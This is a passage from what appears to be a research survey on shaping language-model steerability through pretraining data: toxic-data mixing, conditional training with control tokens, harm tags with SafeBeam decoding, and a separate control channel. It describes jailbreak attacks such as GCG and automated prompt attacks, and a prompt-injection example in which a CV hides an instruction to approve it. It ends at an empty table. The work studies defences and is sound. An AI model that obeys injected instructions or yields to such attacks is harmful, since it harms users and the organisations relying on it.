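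A fairer comparison uses models with similar loss. The model with toxic data has a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the clean model has a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. On Toxigen, the model with toxic data does clearly better, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it scores 14.3 against 13.3, so the advantage disappears.

With weaker steering, the model trained with toxic data keeps some of its advantage on both tests. Weak steering brings it to 20.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needs medium steering, and a loss of 2.72, to reach 20.4. The gap on Toxigen may persist partly because the team also used Toxigen statements to train their toxicity probes, and directions found with one collection of text may work best on that collection.

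The case for toxic data is stronger with prompting and DPO, two interventions that received less attention, because the toxic data reduced toxicity after each one without raising the loss. With a prompt, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the one trained with toxic data is less toxic by 3 points on Toxigen and 6 on Real Toxicity Prompts. DPO gives larger gains. After DPO, the model trained with just 5% toxic text scored 33.9 on Toxigen and 19.9 on Real Toxicity Prompts with a loss of 2.70, compared with 38.9, 29.7 and 2.71 for the clean model.

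Supervised fine-tuning benefited much less, by about two points on each test, and the loss was slightly higher. A model might need DPO's rejected responses to make use of a well-formed concept of toxicity, though this experiment can't settle that. The team also compared their approach with training on text labeled for toxicity, which did well on Toxigen but barely helped on Real Toxicity Prompts.

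The team also ran an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of them against the clean model and 82% against the model with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the success rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. The comparison is also uneven because strong steering left one model with a loss of 2.88 and the other with a loss of 3.23.

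### How far the result might extend

These models are much smaller than current ones. Beam, the open-weight Reflection model described earlier, has about 500 times as many parameters and was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text. Two runs per mixture give only a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The models with toxic data were also trained on more text in total, and the toxicity tests had no control models trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. An automatic scorer can also miss politely worded hostility.

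The experiment also mixed two extreme sources. C4 is cleaner than most web text, and 4chan is far more toxic. Developers usually have to decide how strictly to filter a collection that already contains some abuse, rather than whether to add 4chan, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that abuse they would need to keep to get the benefit.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of how much text a concept needs. They studied factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the model's middle-layer representation of the subject (Miles Davis) and o is the final representation from which it predicts the object (trumpet). They estimated W and b from eight examples.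 They used the formula to edit the subject's representation to try to make the model name another instrument, such as the guitar. The share of successful edits measures how well a simple intervention can control the relation.

That share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times or more. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the model reached it. Below the threshold, a model could know facts without storing them in this simple form. For example, stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text. The model named the constellation correctly 84% of the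 time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

This supports the idea that frequency makes a concept easier to steer, but it also suggests that the benefit is limited. If toxicity behaves like these relations, extra text stops helping once the concept is common enough, and ordinary web text may already contain enough. Larger models also seemed to need fewer examples, so a result from a one-billion-parameter model could overstate what a large one would gain from extra text. Both inferences are uncertain because Merullo and colleagues observed existing models without changing their training data, and because toxicity is a much vaguer concept than a star's constellation.

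A one-billion-parameter model may also be too small to show the full benefit of more text. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that used linear probes to recognize emotions in models with activation spaces of different sizes. The results support the view that a model needs a large enough activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. According to the same paper, a clear direction for a concept also helps people who want to override a model's safety training.

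The Harvard team tested only toxicity, though documents about misaligned AIs have produced a similar pattern. The argument doesn't apply to knowledge such as how to make a weapon, because a model's lack of that knowledge is itself a protection.

### Does a clearer concept steer better?

The explanation assumes that if a probe can read a concept easily, steering can change it easily. Several studies of finished models support this. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer inputs when activations for examples with and without a behavior were further apart along the steering direction, relative to their spread. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between how well steering works and a measure of how directly a model's output layer can read the concept.

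Overlap between neighboring concepts can be harmless. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes directions for 1,036 concepts in each of three models, and related concepts often had similar directions. To check whether these were still distinct, the researchers built each direction twice, from separate halves of the data. The nearest other concept was always at least 2.4 times as far away as the estimated error in the direction. The entanglement measure can't distinguish harmless overlap from harmful overlap. A toxicity direction close to an anger direction would score high, even though a developer might not mind reducing both.

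But a good probe does not guarantee good steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. Linear probes and differences between average activations were almost equally good at detection, ranking a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. When added to the activations to steer the models, however, the probe directions scored 0.098 and the difference directions 0.239, on a scale from 0 to 2. The higher probe accuracy in the Harvard models is therefore weak evidence about steering, and the toxicity scores after intervention matter more.

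### Activation steering compared with prompting

AxBench also raises the question of whether activation steering is worth preparing for. A judge model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. Three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741, and the best activation method, ReFT-r1, which learns its direction from training examples, averaged 0.543. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, where prompting improved greatly.

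Some later work has narrowed the gap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of directions with only a few active at a time, had scored poorly on AxBench. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), this was partly because of which directions were chosen. Selecting those with a strong effect on the model's output nearly tripled the steering scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) chose directions by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. Their results came close to those of a common form of fine-tuning, but not to those of prompting.

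Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompting works better. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Standard activation steering applies the same strength at every token, so they trained a method that sets the strength at each token from the activations themselves, to imitate a prompt's effect. The table gives scores on two of AxBench's test sets, both from the models' layer 20.

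| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Activation steering can thus beat prompting on this benchmark, but the improvement comes from expressing the concept more strongly, and the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. With the best activation method, Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of formatting instructions, such as requests for a set number of sections. It followed 86% with prompting and 93% with the two combined.

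Prompting again does better when more kinds of side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation method expressed concepts better than prompting without causing more side effects overall on either of its two Gemma models. However, users can increase the strength of activation steering further than a prompt allows. On the smaller model, prompting kept its full effect on questions in other languages, while adding the difference between average activations kept only 46% of its effect.

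All of these comparisons use models that have learned to follow instructions. The Harvard models had not, and prompting affected them much less. A request for respectful text left the clean model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts almost unchanged, while steering more than halved it. A developer who expects people to steer the base model directly has a reason to make its activations easy to control. That reason is weaker for an assistant, because prompts work well on assistants and post-training can change the steering directions that worked in the base model, as Du and colleagues found for refusal. The gains under DPO are the better argument for using toxic data for an assistant.

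### Keeping the content without the toxic form

A developer could also keep harmful material in pretraining but rewrite it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as the Harvard team used. Another model had rewritten harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. The worst pages became requests followed by refusals, and in some versions special tags marked harmful text. The researchers added this material from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Until the material was added, the models were trained only on safe text.

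With ordinary sampling, the base models trained without the material were the least safe when given the opening of a harmful text to complete. The safest were those trained with the material added after 20% or 60% of training. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text best when the material was included from the start, especially with tags. Starting early also gave the best results when the researchers used the tags to steer the model away from harmful continuations. So the models with the clearest internal concept responded best to steering, as the Harvard team would predict, but were not the safest by default.

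The experiment is not a replication, because no model was trained on raw toxic text instead of the rewritten text. The safe-only training data also lacked the explanations and refusals, so Sam and colleagues can't attribute the difference to knowledge of harmful subjects alone. Still, adding the rewritten material improved both default behavior and steering, whereas adding 4chan text made default behavior worse. Developers may therefore be able to give a model a clear concept of harm without making the base model more toxic.

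## Labelling text as good or bad during pretraining

Developers can also leave undesirable text as it is and label it, a method called *conditional training*. A model trained on unlabelled 4chan posts writes more like 4chan under a neutral prompt. If a warning comes before every such post, the model can still learn what the posts are like, but it also learns that they follow the warning. Users can then ask for text unlike those posts.

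### How conditional training works

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, began with an automatic scorer. They split each document into sentences, or into lines if it was computer code, and scored every one. Before each sentence that met a threshold they put a control token meaning "good", and before every other sentence they put one meaning "bad". The model then trained on all of the text, labels included, by ordinary next-token prediction. For a document with sentences x¹ to xⁿ and labels c¹ to cⁿ, training maximizes

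log π_θ(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

which splits into two parts for each sentence:

Σᵢ [log π_θ(cⁱ | everything earlier) + log π_θ(xⁱ | everything earlier, cⁱ)]

The first part teaches the model to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. The second teaches it what good and bad sentences look like.

To get good text, a user puts the "good" token at the start of the prompt. When the model generated prose, the researchers also set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so it couldn't switch to "bad" partway through. They left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled during training, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

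In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the effect of the "good" token with Bayes' rule:

π(x | good) ∝ π(x) · P(good | x)

Each text's new probability is its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the scorer would label it good. If the scorer never made mistakes, this would be the ideal intervention described earlier, the one with the smallest KL divergence. With a real scorer, the model learns to produce whatever the scorer tends to label good, including text that it labels wrongly.

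Suppose 1% of sentences in a collection contain the word "idiot", and the scorer labels 90% of all sentences "good" but only a fifth of those with the word. A model that has learned these proportions uses the word in about 0.2% of sentences after "good" and 8% after "bad", so the label can make the word either rarer or more common than it is in the collection.

The idea goes back at least to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text in which every sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, books, product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The code changed how the model continued the same opening words. Given "A knife", it wrote a scene with screaming after the horror code and a four-star review of kitchen knives after the reviews code. Users could also specify the review's rating, or make up a web address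 and get text that matched its topic and date.

Such codes need no extra labelling because they come with the data, but they show only where a text came from. Korbak and colleagues wanted labels that showed whether people would object to a text. They found that labelling single sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents.

### Labelling compared with filtering

The 2023 experiments used models with 124 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than Beam, and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. They covered three tasks, each with its own scorer:

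- For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic.
- For personal data, a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character.
- For Python code, a checker counted departures from PEP 8, the language's style guide, per character.

On each task, the researchers compared standard pretraining with five objectives that use the scores. The table's last column gives the toxicity models' average results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each GLUE task.

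| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The same as other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Keeps it, after a "bad" token | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood training | Makes its tokens less probable | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights it by how its score compares with the model's own estimate | 66.0 |
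| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 |

The researchers then sampled 4,096 short texts from each model. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for the standard model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, a 92% reduction. Of the five objectives, conditional training reduced toxicity most and kept the model's output closest to that of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a reference for general ability. It also scored best on avoiding personal data, though filtering did better on Python style.

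The same classifier was used to label the training text and score the results, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding text that the classifier rates as toxic, whether or not people would. The threshold was also strict. A sentence counted as "good" only if the classifier gave it a toxicity probability below about 0.0006, far less than the average for text written by the standard model. The "bad" text must therefore have included many sentences that few people would find offensive.

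Filtering was the strongest alternative and came first or second on every task. But on personal data and Python style, it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other objective did. A plausible reason is that filtering discards useful text along with the bad. The filtered model was also trained on the remaining documents more than once, to keep the total number of training tokens the same.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping bad text, because filtering removed whole documents while conditional training labelled individual sentences. Korbak calls this mismatch unfortunate in his thesis, but explains that a model trained on documents with sentences missing would need further changes before it could write complete documents. When models had 100 attempts at each coding problem, filtering was the only one of the five objectives that matched standard pretraining at producing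 working code.

Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to write prompts meant to draw out bad behavior from the models. Over ten rounds, it built on the prompts that had worked best so far. On toxicity and personal data, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times better than the standard model's. But the prompts kept getting more effective against every model, with no sign of leveling off.

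The conditional model also has a weakness that the averages don't show. On toxicity, the most effective prompt drew responses with an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one. On personal data, the conditional model did worse, scoring 0.058 to the standard model's 0.036. The prompt that succeeded against it was a list of email addresses. After such a list, another address is probably so likely that a single "good" token at the start can't prevent it. Castillo and colleagues, who extend the two labels to a large vocabulary of features, keep the labels separate from the text partly so that they still work when the text suggests the opposite.

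### Labelling from the start or only at the end

Developers could instead pretrain a model normally and introduce the scores later. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took standard models after 50% or 90% of pretraining and fine-tuned them with each of the five objectives for the rest of the training budget. All the models were therefore trained on about the same amount of text.

On personal data, labels throughout training gave a score of 0.0013, while fine-tuning gave 0.0018 when it covered the last half of training and 0.0023 when it covered the last tenth. The paper lists the shorter fine-tuning run as 3.3 billion tokens, which looks like a misprint, since that was the entire training budget and the description of the method gives 300 million. Models trained with labels from the start also resisted attack better on toxicity and personal data. On personal data, such a model took ten rounds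 of attack to behave as badly as a fine-tuned one did after one round.

The researchers conclude that models should learn good behavior from the outset instead of learning bad behavior and then unlearning it. But the models with early labels may have behaved better simply because they saw more labelled text. The researchers say that how well a model behaves depends closely on how much feedback it gets, and their experiment can't separate the amount of labelled text from its timing. The results do suggest diminishing returns, because cutting the labelled text to about a tenth less than doubled the rate at which the model produced personal data. According to the paper, Google later got good results on toxicity with its PaLM 2 model by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining text.

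The experiment also doesn't show that labels beat modern post-training. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out of the comparison because it gave them worse results than supervised fine-tuning. Assistants today go through several kinds of post-training, with far better data than a sentence scorer can provide. On the other hand, the experiment fine-tuned on 10% or 50% of all tokens, which is much more than usual. Two projects that the paper cites for comparison used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

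### What the model does without a label

All of the conditional model's scores come from prompts that began with the "good" token, so they don't measure its default behavior, which could be quite different.

The training objective indicates what to expect. Without a label in its prompt, the model first predicts one, choosing "good" and "bad" as often as they occurred in training, and then writes text to match. A perfectly trained model would produce each text with probability

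π(x) = P(good) π(x | good) + P(bad) π(x | bad)

which is exactly how often the text occurs in the training data. Standard pretraining aims for the same distribution, so the conditional model should be about as toxic by default as the standard one. If somebody blocks the control tokens without supplying one, the model has to continue from a kind of input it has rarely seen, and its behavior is harder to predict.

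Compared with standard pretraining, conditional training improves steerability with little or no harm to default behavior. It requires one token, and GLUE scores hardly change. Adding raw toxic text also made models easier to steer, but it made their default behavior worse.

The harder choice is between labelling and filtering, because filtering improves the default. If the unlabelled default has a toxicity of 0.0141 and the "good" token is present in a fraction p of uses, average toxicity is 0.0141 − 0.0130p. If filtering brought the default down to an illustrative 0.003, labelling would give lower average toxicity only when p was above about 85%. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the "good" token to every prompt and reject prompts that contain the "bad" one. A company that publishes the weights can do neither, and it also gives everyone a token for generating toxic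 text. Some fine-tuning methods deliberately use the same kind of separation to confine bad behavior to a marked context.

Training with labels could also harm a model's general ability when its prompt has none. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, measured this harm and found a way to avoid it. They put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text, then left the domain names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would get used to working without them. The table shows results for models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens and tested without domain names in their prompts.

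| Addresses in the training text | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| On every page | 50.3 |
| On 90% of pages throughout training | 56.4 |
| On every page for the first 90% of training, then on none | 56.7 |

The model trained with a web address on every page did much worse on text without them. A final stage of training without addresses more than made up for this, and the resulting model matched a standard one trained on 240 billion tokens. Each figure comes from a single training run.

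The addresses could still steer the labelled model after the final stage. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its writing several times less toxic than the standard model's writing without an address. The address also made the standard model's writing less toxic, but the effect was smaller. On a test of commonsense questions without worked examples, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia website's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Invented addresses, one designed for each of the ten tests, also raised the labelled model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, but barely changed the standard model's.

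So the same model can behave well without a label and still be steered with one. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training, which matters to anyone who wants to use such labels in a finished assistant.

They also replaced each address with a random string, and the average score stayed the same. To improve general ability, a label seems to need only to group related pages together. But steering requires real addresses, because a user can make up a suitable address only if the model has learned what real ones mean.

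*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels speed up pretraining, while coarse labels make no noticeable difference. Models trained with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores in front of the text needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. A developer who labels text only as "good" or "bad" should therefore expect the model to be easier to steer, but not to learn faster.

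Detailed labels may have a hidden drawback, however. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa et al., 2025) tested this with artificial languages. The researchers built each sentence in five steps, using one of two sets of rules at each step, which gave 32 possible grammars. They trained models with labels that identified the rules for none, one, three or all five of the steps, and in every case left half of the training sentences unlabelled. They then gave each model the first few tokens of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

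| Steps covered by the labels | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. They had learned to get the grammar from the label and were worse at working it out from a few tokens. Linear probes supported this explanation. After five tokens, they could identify the grammar no better than chance in models whose labels covered three or five steps. With longer prompts, the difference mostly disappeared.

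A "good" or "bad" label is most like the case with one step, which did almost no damage to the default. A large vocabulary of labels could do more, especially when a user types only a few words. Gao and colleagues' averages might not reveal this damage, because their tests put five worked examples in the prompt, which gave the model plenty of context. Real language also contains far more clues than an artificial grammar, so the damage is probably milder in practice than in these results.

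### Tagging harmful passages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with the rewriting methods that Sam and colleagues later used. Two classifiers rated the harmfulness of each web page from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher rating. They turned pages rated 1 to 3 into explanations and pages rated 4 or 5 into refusals. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They also turned the refusals into short educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

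They also inserted a *harm tag*, a special token meaning that the surrounding text might be unsafe. They placed it at random in 5% of the positions in passages rated unsafe, and never in safe ones. They tested rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% worked best.

Unlike the "good" token, the harm tag does not go in the prompt. The model learns to predict where it will appear, and this prediction works as a built-in detector. In unsafe text the next token is the tag about one time in twenty, so the probability that the model gives to the tag should be roughly

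P(tag next) ≈ 0.05 × P(the text is unsafe)

A decoding method called *SafeBeam* uses this probability to choose what the model writes. It is a version of beam search, which keeps several partial replies going at once. For every new token, SafeBeam

1. extends each partial reply with several likely next tokens
2. asks the model how probable the harm tag would be after each extension
3. discards the half of the extensions with the highest tag probability
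4. keeps the most probable of the remaining extensions and repeats.

SafeBeam needs much more computation than ordinary decoding because it checks every extension separately. It also compares extensions only with one another, so if all of them are harmful, it keeps the less harmful half. In principle, the warning might also weaken gradually over a long reply, because SafeBeam always writes without tags and a long stretch without tags is evidence that a text is safe. A harmful passage of 100 tokens in the training data has only a 0.6% chance of containing no tag.

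The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured their attack success rate, or how often they went along with harmful requests. Base models don't yet follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the openings of harmful texts to complete. The standard base model completed 44% of them harmfully and the safety-pretrained one 11%, so the method improves default behavior.

After instruction tuning that included safety examples, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so safety pretraining no longer gave an advantage on this test. The advantage reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The attack success rate rose to 38.8% for the standard model, but only to 8.4% for the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam. Safety pretraining did not reduce helpfulness on 300 harmless requests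 that sounded suspicious.

The next table shows what each part contributed, as measured after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With educational texts added as well | 20.0% |
| With the harm tag added as well, and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

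Removing all the unsafe text made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) gives a similar warning about filtering. Both are compatible with the Anthropic experiment on weapons information, in which filtering reduced what the model could do. Filtering offers less protection against a model agreeing to harmful requests, because agreeing often requires no rare knowledge.

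The changes to the text roughly halved the rate without any special decoding, and using the tag with SafeBeam then more than halved the remaining rate. The method therefore improved both default behavior, through the changes to the text, and steerability, through the tag. Someone who runs the model with ordinary decoding benefits only from the improvement in default behavior.

The researchers also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for a model trained with the tag throughout pretraining. They take this as evidence that such an association has to form early to last. But they describe the late-tag model as having had standard pretraining, so it was probably also trained without the rewritten pages, refusals and educational texts. A fairer comparison might set each model against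 one trained on the same text without the tag. The late tag then lowers the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, a reduction of about a quarter, and the early tag lowers it from 20.0% to about 8%, well over half. Early tagging still has the larger effect, but its advantage is smaller than a direct comparison of 30% with 8% suggests.

### When labelling should start

Sam and colleagues studied whether all this material has to be included from the start of pretraining. They tested both the base models discussed earlier and the same models after further training. The table shows the starting point, as a percentage of pretraining, that gave the lowest attack success rate at each stage.

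| Model tested | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning, under automated attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The poor result for the base model trained only on safe text agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone can backfire.

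The best time to start depended on whether the developer planned to steer the model. SafeBeam relies on an accurate link between the tag and harmful content, and Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs all of pretraining to learn this link reliably. Under ordinary decoding, a later start worked better. They hypothesize that a model first needs a stable grasp of language and facts, and that safety material introduced too early might teach only shallow rules. They did not test either explanation directly.

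The last row of the table is an exception. It covers GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies. Against this attack, SafeBeam protected models with a 20% or 60% start considerably better than those with tags from the beginning. The models with early tags had the clearest internal concept of harm, so a developer who expects such attacks can't assume that the most steerable model is the safest.

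Starting early did little harm in other respects. Average accuracy on seven tests of general ability was 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only. Most of that difference came from trivia questions, where accuracy was 12.7% with the early start and 6.0% with safe text only, perhaps because the rewritten pages preserved facts that the safe text lacked. Under ordinary decoding, models with an early start refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

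A model that starts seeing safety material later also sees less of it. If the material is introduced at the start of training, it is in the mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion if it is introduced at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that more material did not consistently make models safer, so the total amount can't be the whole explanation. That rules out a simple rule that more is better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, and a start at 20% or 60% might come closest to it. To separate timing from amount, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of safety material and vary only when they introduce it.

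## Giving the model a separate channel for control

A control token shares the prompt with other text, which can outweigh it. This happened to Korbak and colleagues' "good" token when the prompt was a list of email addresses. Castillo and colleagues therefore built two models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, that take control signals through a separate input, which the text can't write to. The models learned to use this input from the start of pretraining.

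### One input for instructions and data

A company might ask an assistant to judge whether a job applicant's CV meets its requirements. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the assistant to approve it, the assistant may obey. David C uses this example to explain *prompt injection* in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can remove it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model does not have this separation, because it receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the data or train the model to give instructions priority, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no defense will ever stop prompt injection completely.

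Text can also change a model's behavior without containing any instruction. Castillo and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Let f be the source of a text. The model doesn't receive f as an input, so its prediction has to combine both possibilities:

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, f) · p(f | x₍<ₜ₎)

The first factor is the probability of the next token if the text comes from source f. The second is the probability of that source given the text so far, which depends on whoever writes the text. Suppose a passage is 99% likely to come from Wikipedia, and somebody adds sentences that are each four times as common on Reddit as on Wikipedia. After three such sentences, the probability of Wikipedia is 61%. After five it is 9%, and the model has more or less switched to writing like Reddit.

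Bigelow and colleagues saw a similar switch in their tests with undesirable characters. As examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then jumped, then leveled off. Activation steering changed how many examples it took to reach the jump, but enough text can cancel steering of a fixed strength.

If the model receives f through a separate input, it predicts p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, f), so the second factor disappears. Reddit-like sentences can still influence the next word, but they no longer change which source the model imitates.

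### What the channel carries

A label with two values would be too crude for most purposes. Castillo and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that could describe almost any text, and they took it from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that had at first steered poorly on AxBench. Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, describe a common version:

c = TopK(E(h)), ĥ = D(c)

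E turns the activation vector h into a list of thousands of numbers, TopK sets all but the K largest to zero, and D uses those that remain to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Each position in the list is called a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent something recognizable, such as website addresses.

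Castillo and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Many of the features were redundant or hard to interpret, so they had another language model discard the poor ones. They then grouped the remaining features that had similar descriptions and kept the groups that best covered their training text. For Mancelle-3B, this left 844 groups, or *units*, each with a short description.

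They then divided the pretraining documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens. For each segment, they

1. ran Gemma on that segment alone and recorded which units became active
2. chose a random number of the most active units, from 1 to 48, and up to 48 inactive ones
3. passed this list to an encoder, a second network as deep and wide as the one that writes the text
4. trained the text network to predict the segment from the earlier text and the encoder's output.

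The text network reads from the encoder through *cross-attention*, which lets each position in one network look up information in another. The connection runs one way, so the text network can't change what the encoder holds.

During training, the units describe text that the model has yet to predict. During generation, that text doesn't exist yet, so the model also learns to predict the units of the next segment. If nobody steers, these predictions serve as the control signal. To steer toward a concept, a user can supply examples of text with and without it. The software identifies the units that distinguish the two sets and either blends them with the predicted units or uses them instead. A one-sentence description of the concept also works, but somewhat less well.

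Tack and colleagues had already used autoencoder features in pretraining. Their 1.38-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one after 21.5% less training text, and turning up the website feature made a smaller version produce web addresses. But their model always predicts its features from the text and inserts them into the same stream, so whoever writes the text still influences the features. Mancelle works the same way unless somebody steers it.

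### Why the model learns to use the channel

A network can learn to ignore an extra input. Castillo and colleagues show when it has a reason not to. Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F the units supplied through the channel. However well it learns, a model that ignores F can't bring its average loss on a segment below H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. A model that uses F can get down to H(Y|C,F). The difference is the conditional mutual information,

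I(Y;F|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F)

and the model can gain it only by reading the channel.

For example, suppose the next segment is equally likely to be about any of eight topics, and F names the right one. Reading F lowers the model's loss on that segment by ln 8, about 2.08 nats. If the earlier text had already made the topic clear, reading F would not lower the loss, and training would not teach the model to read it.

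Most documents stay on one subject, so the earlier text often makes the channel redundant. To prevent this, the researchers *spliced* the documents by cutting them at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffling the continuations, so a passage about volcanoes might be followed by one about mortgages. At these joins, only the units indicate the new subject. The inactive units on the list also become more useful there, because the researchers chose ones that would have been strongly active in the original continuation. For example, an inactive unit for volcanoes would indicate that the new passage isn't about them. In a test at the 400M size, splicing made Mancelle 12.2% more steerable at full strength without affecting fluency.

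The formula also explains a result from Higuchi and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages. Models trained with labels predicted text better than unlabelled models when they received the labels at test time, but no better on average when they didn't. Similarly, Mancelle computes its own predictions from C, so they contain no information beyond C and the channel can't improve its unsteered writing. Features of the real continuation reveal a great deal about it. An older version of Mancelle-3B scored 92% on MMLU when the researchers supplied features computed from the correct answers, while the released version scores 35% using its own predictions.

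A model would read the channel because, in pretraining, the units described the true continuation, so relying on them improved its predictions. But this argument doesn't establish that the channel will prevail when the text conflicts with it. Only experiments can show whether the model still relies on the units when somebody writes text designed to defeat them.

### Steering under attack

Castillo and colleagues took concepts such as rental services and ecological interactions from AxBench, and used its 0-to-2 score for how clearly a reply expresses a concept. They compared Mancelle-3B with three open models of similar size, then tested whether three attacks could remove the concept while leaving the reply usable. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight additions to the user's prompt and kept those that worked. The second used a model trained by reinforcement learning against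 one concept at a time. Both relied only on the target model's replies. The third used access to the target model itself to optimize numerical inputs that need not correspond to real words.

The percentages in the table show how much of the pre-attack score remained after the attack. The column for the trained attacker includes only concepts that the method had steered successfully beforehand.

| Model and steering method | Score before attack | After prompt search | Concepts removed by trained attacker | After numerical attack |
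|---|---|---|---|---|
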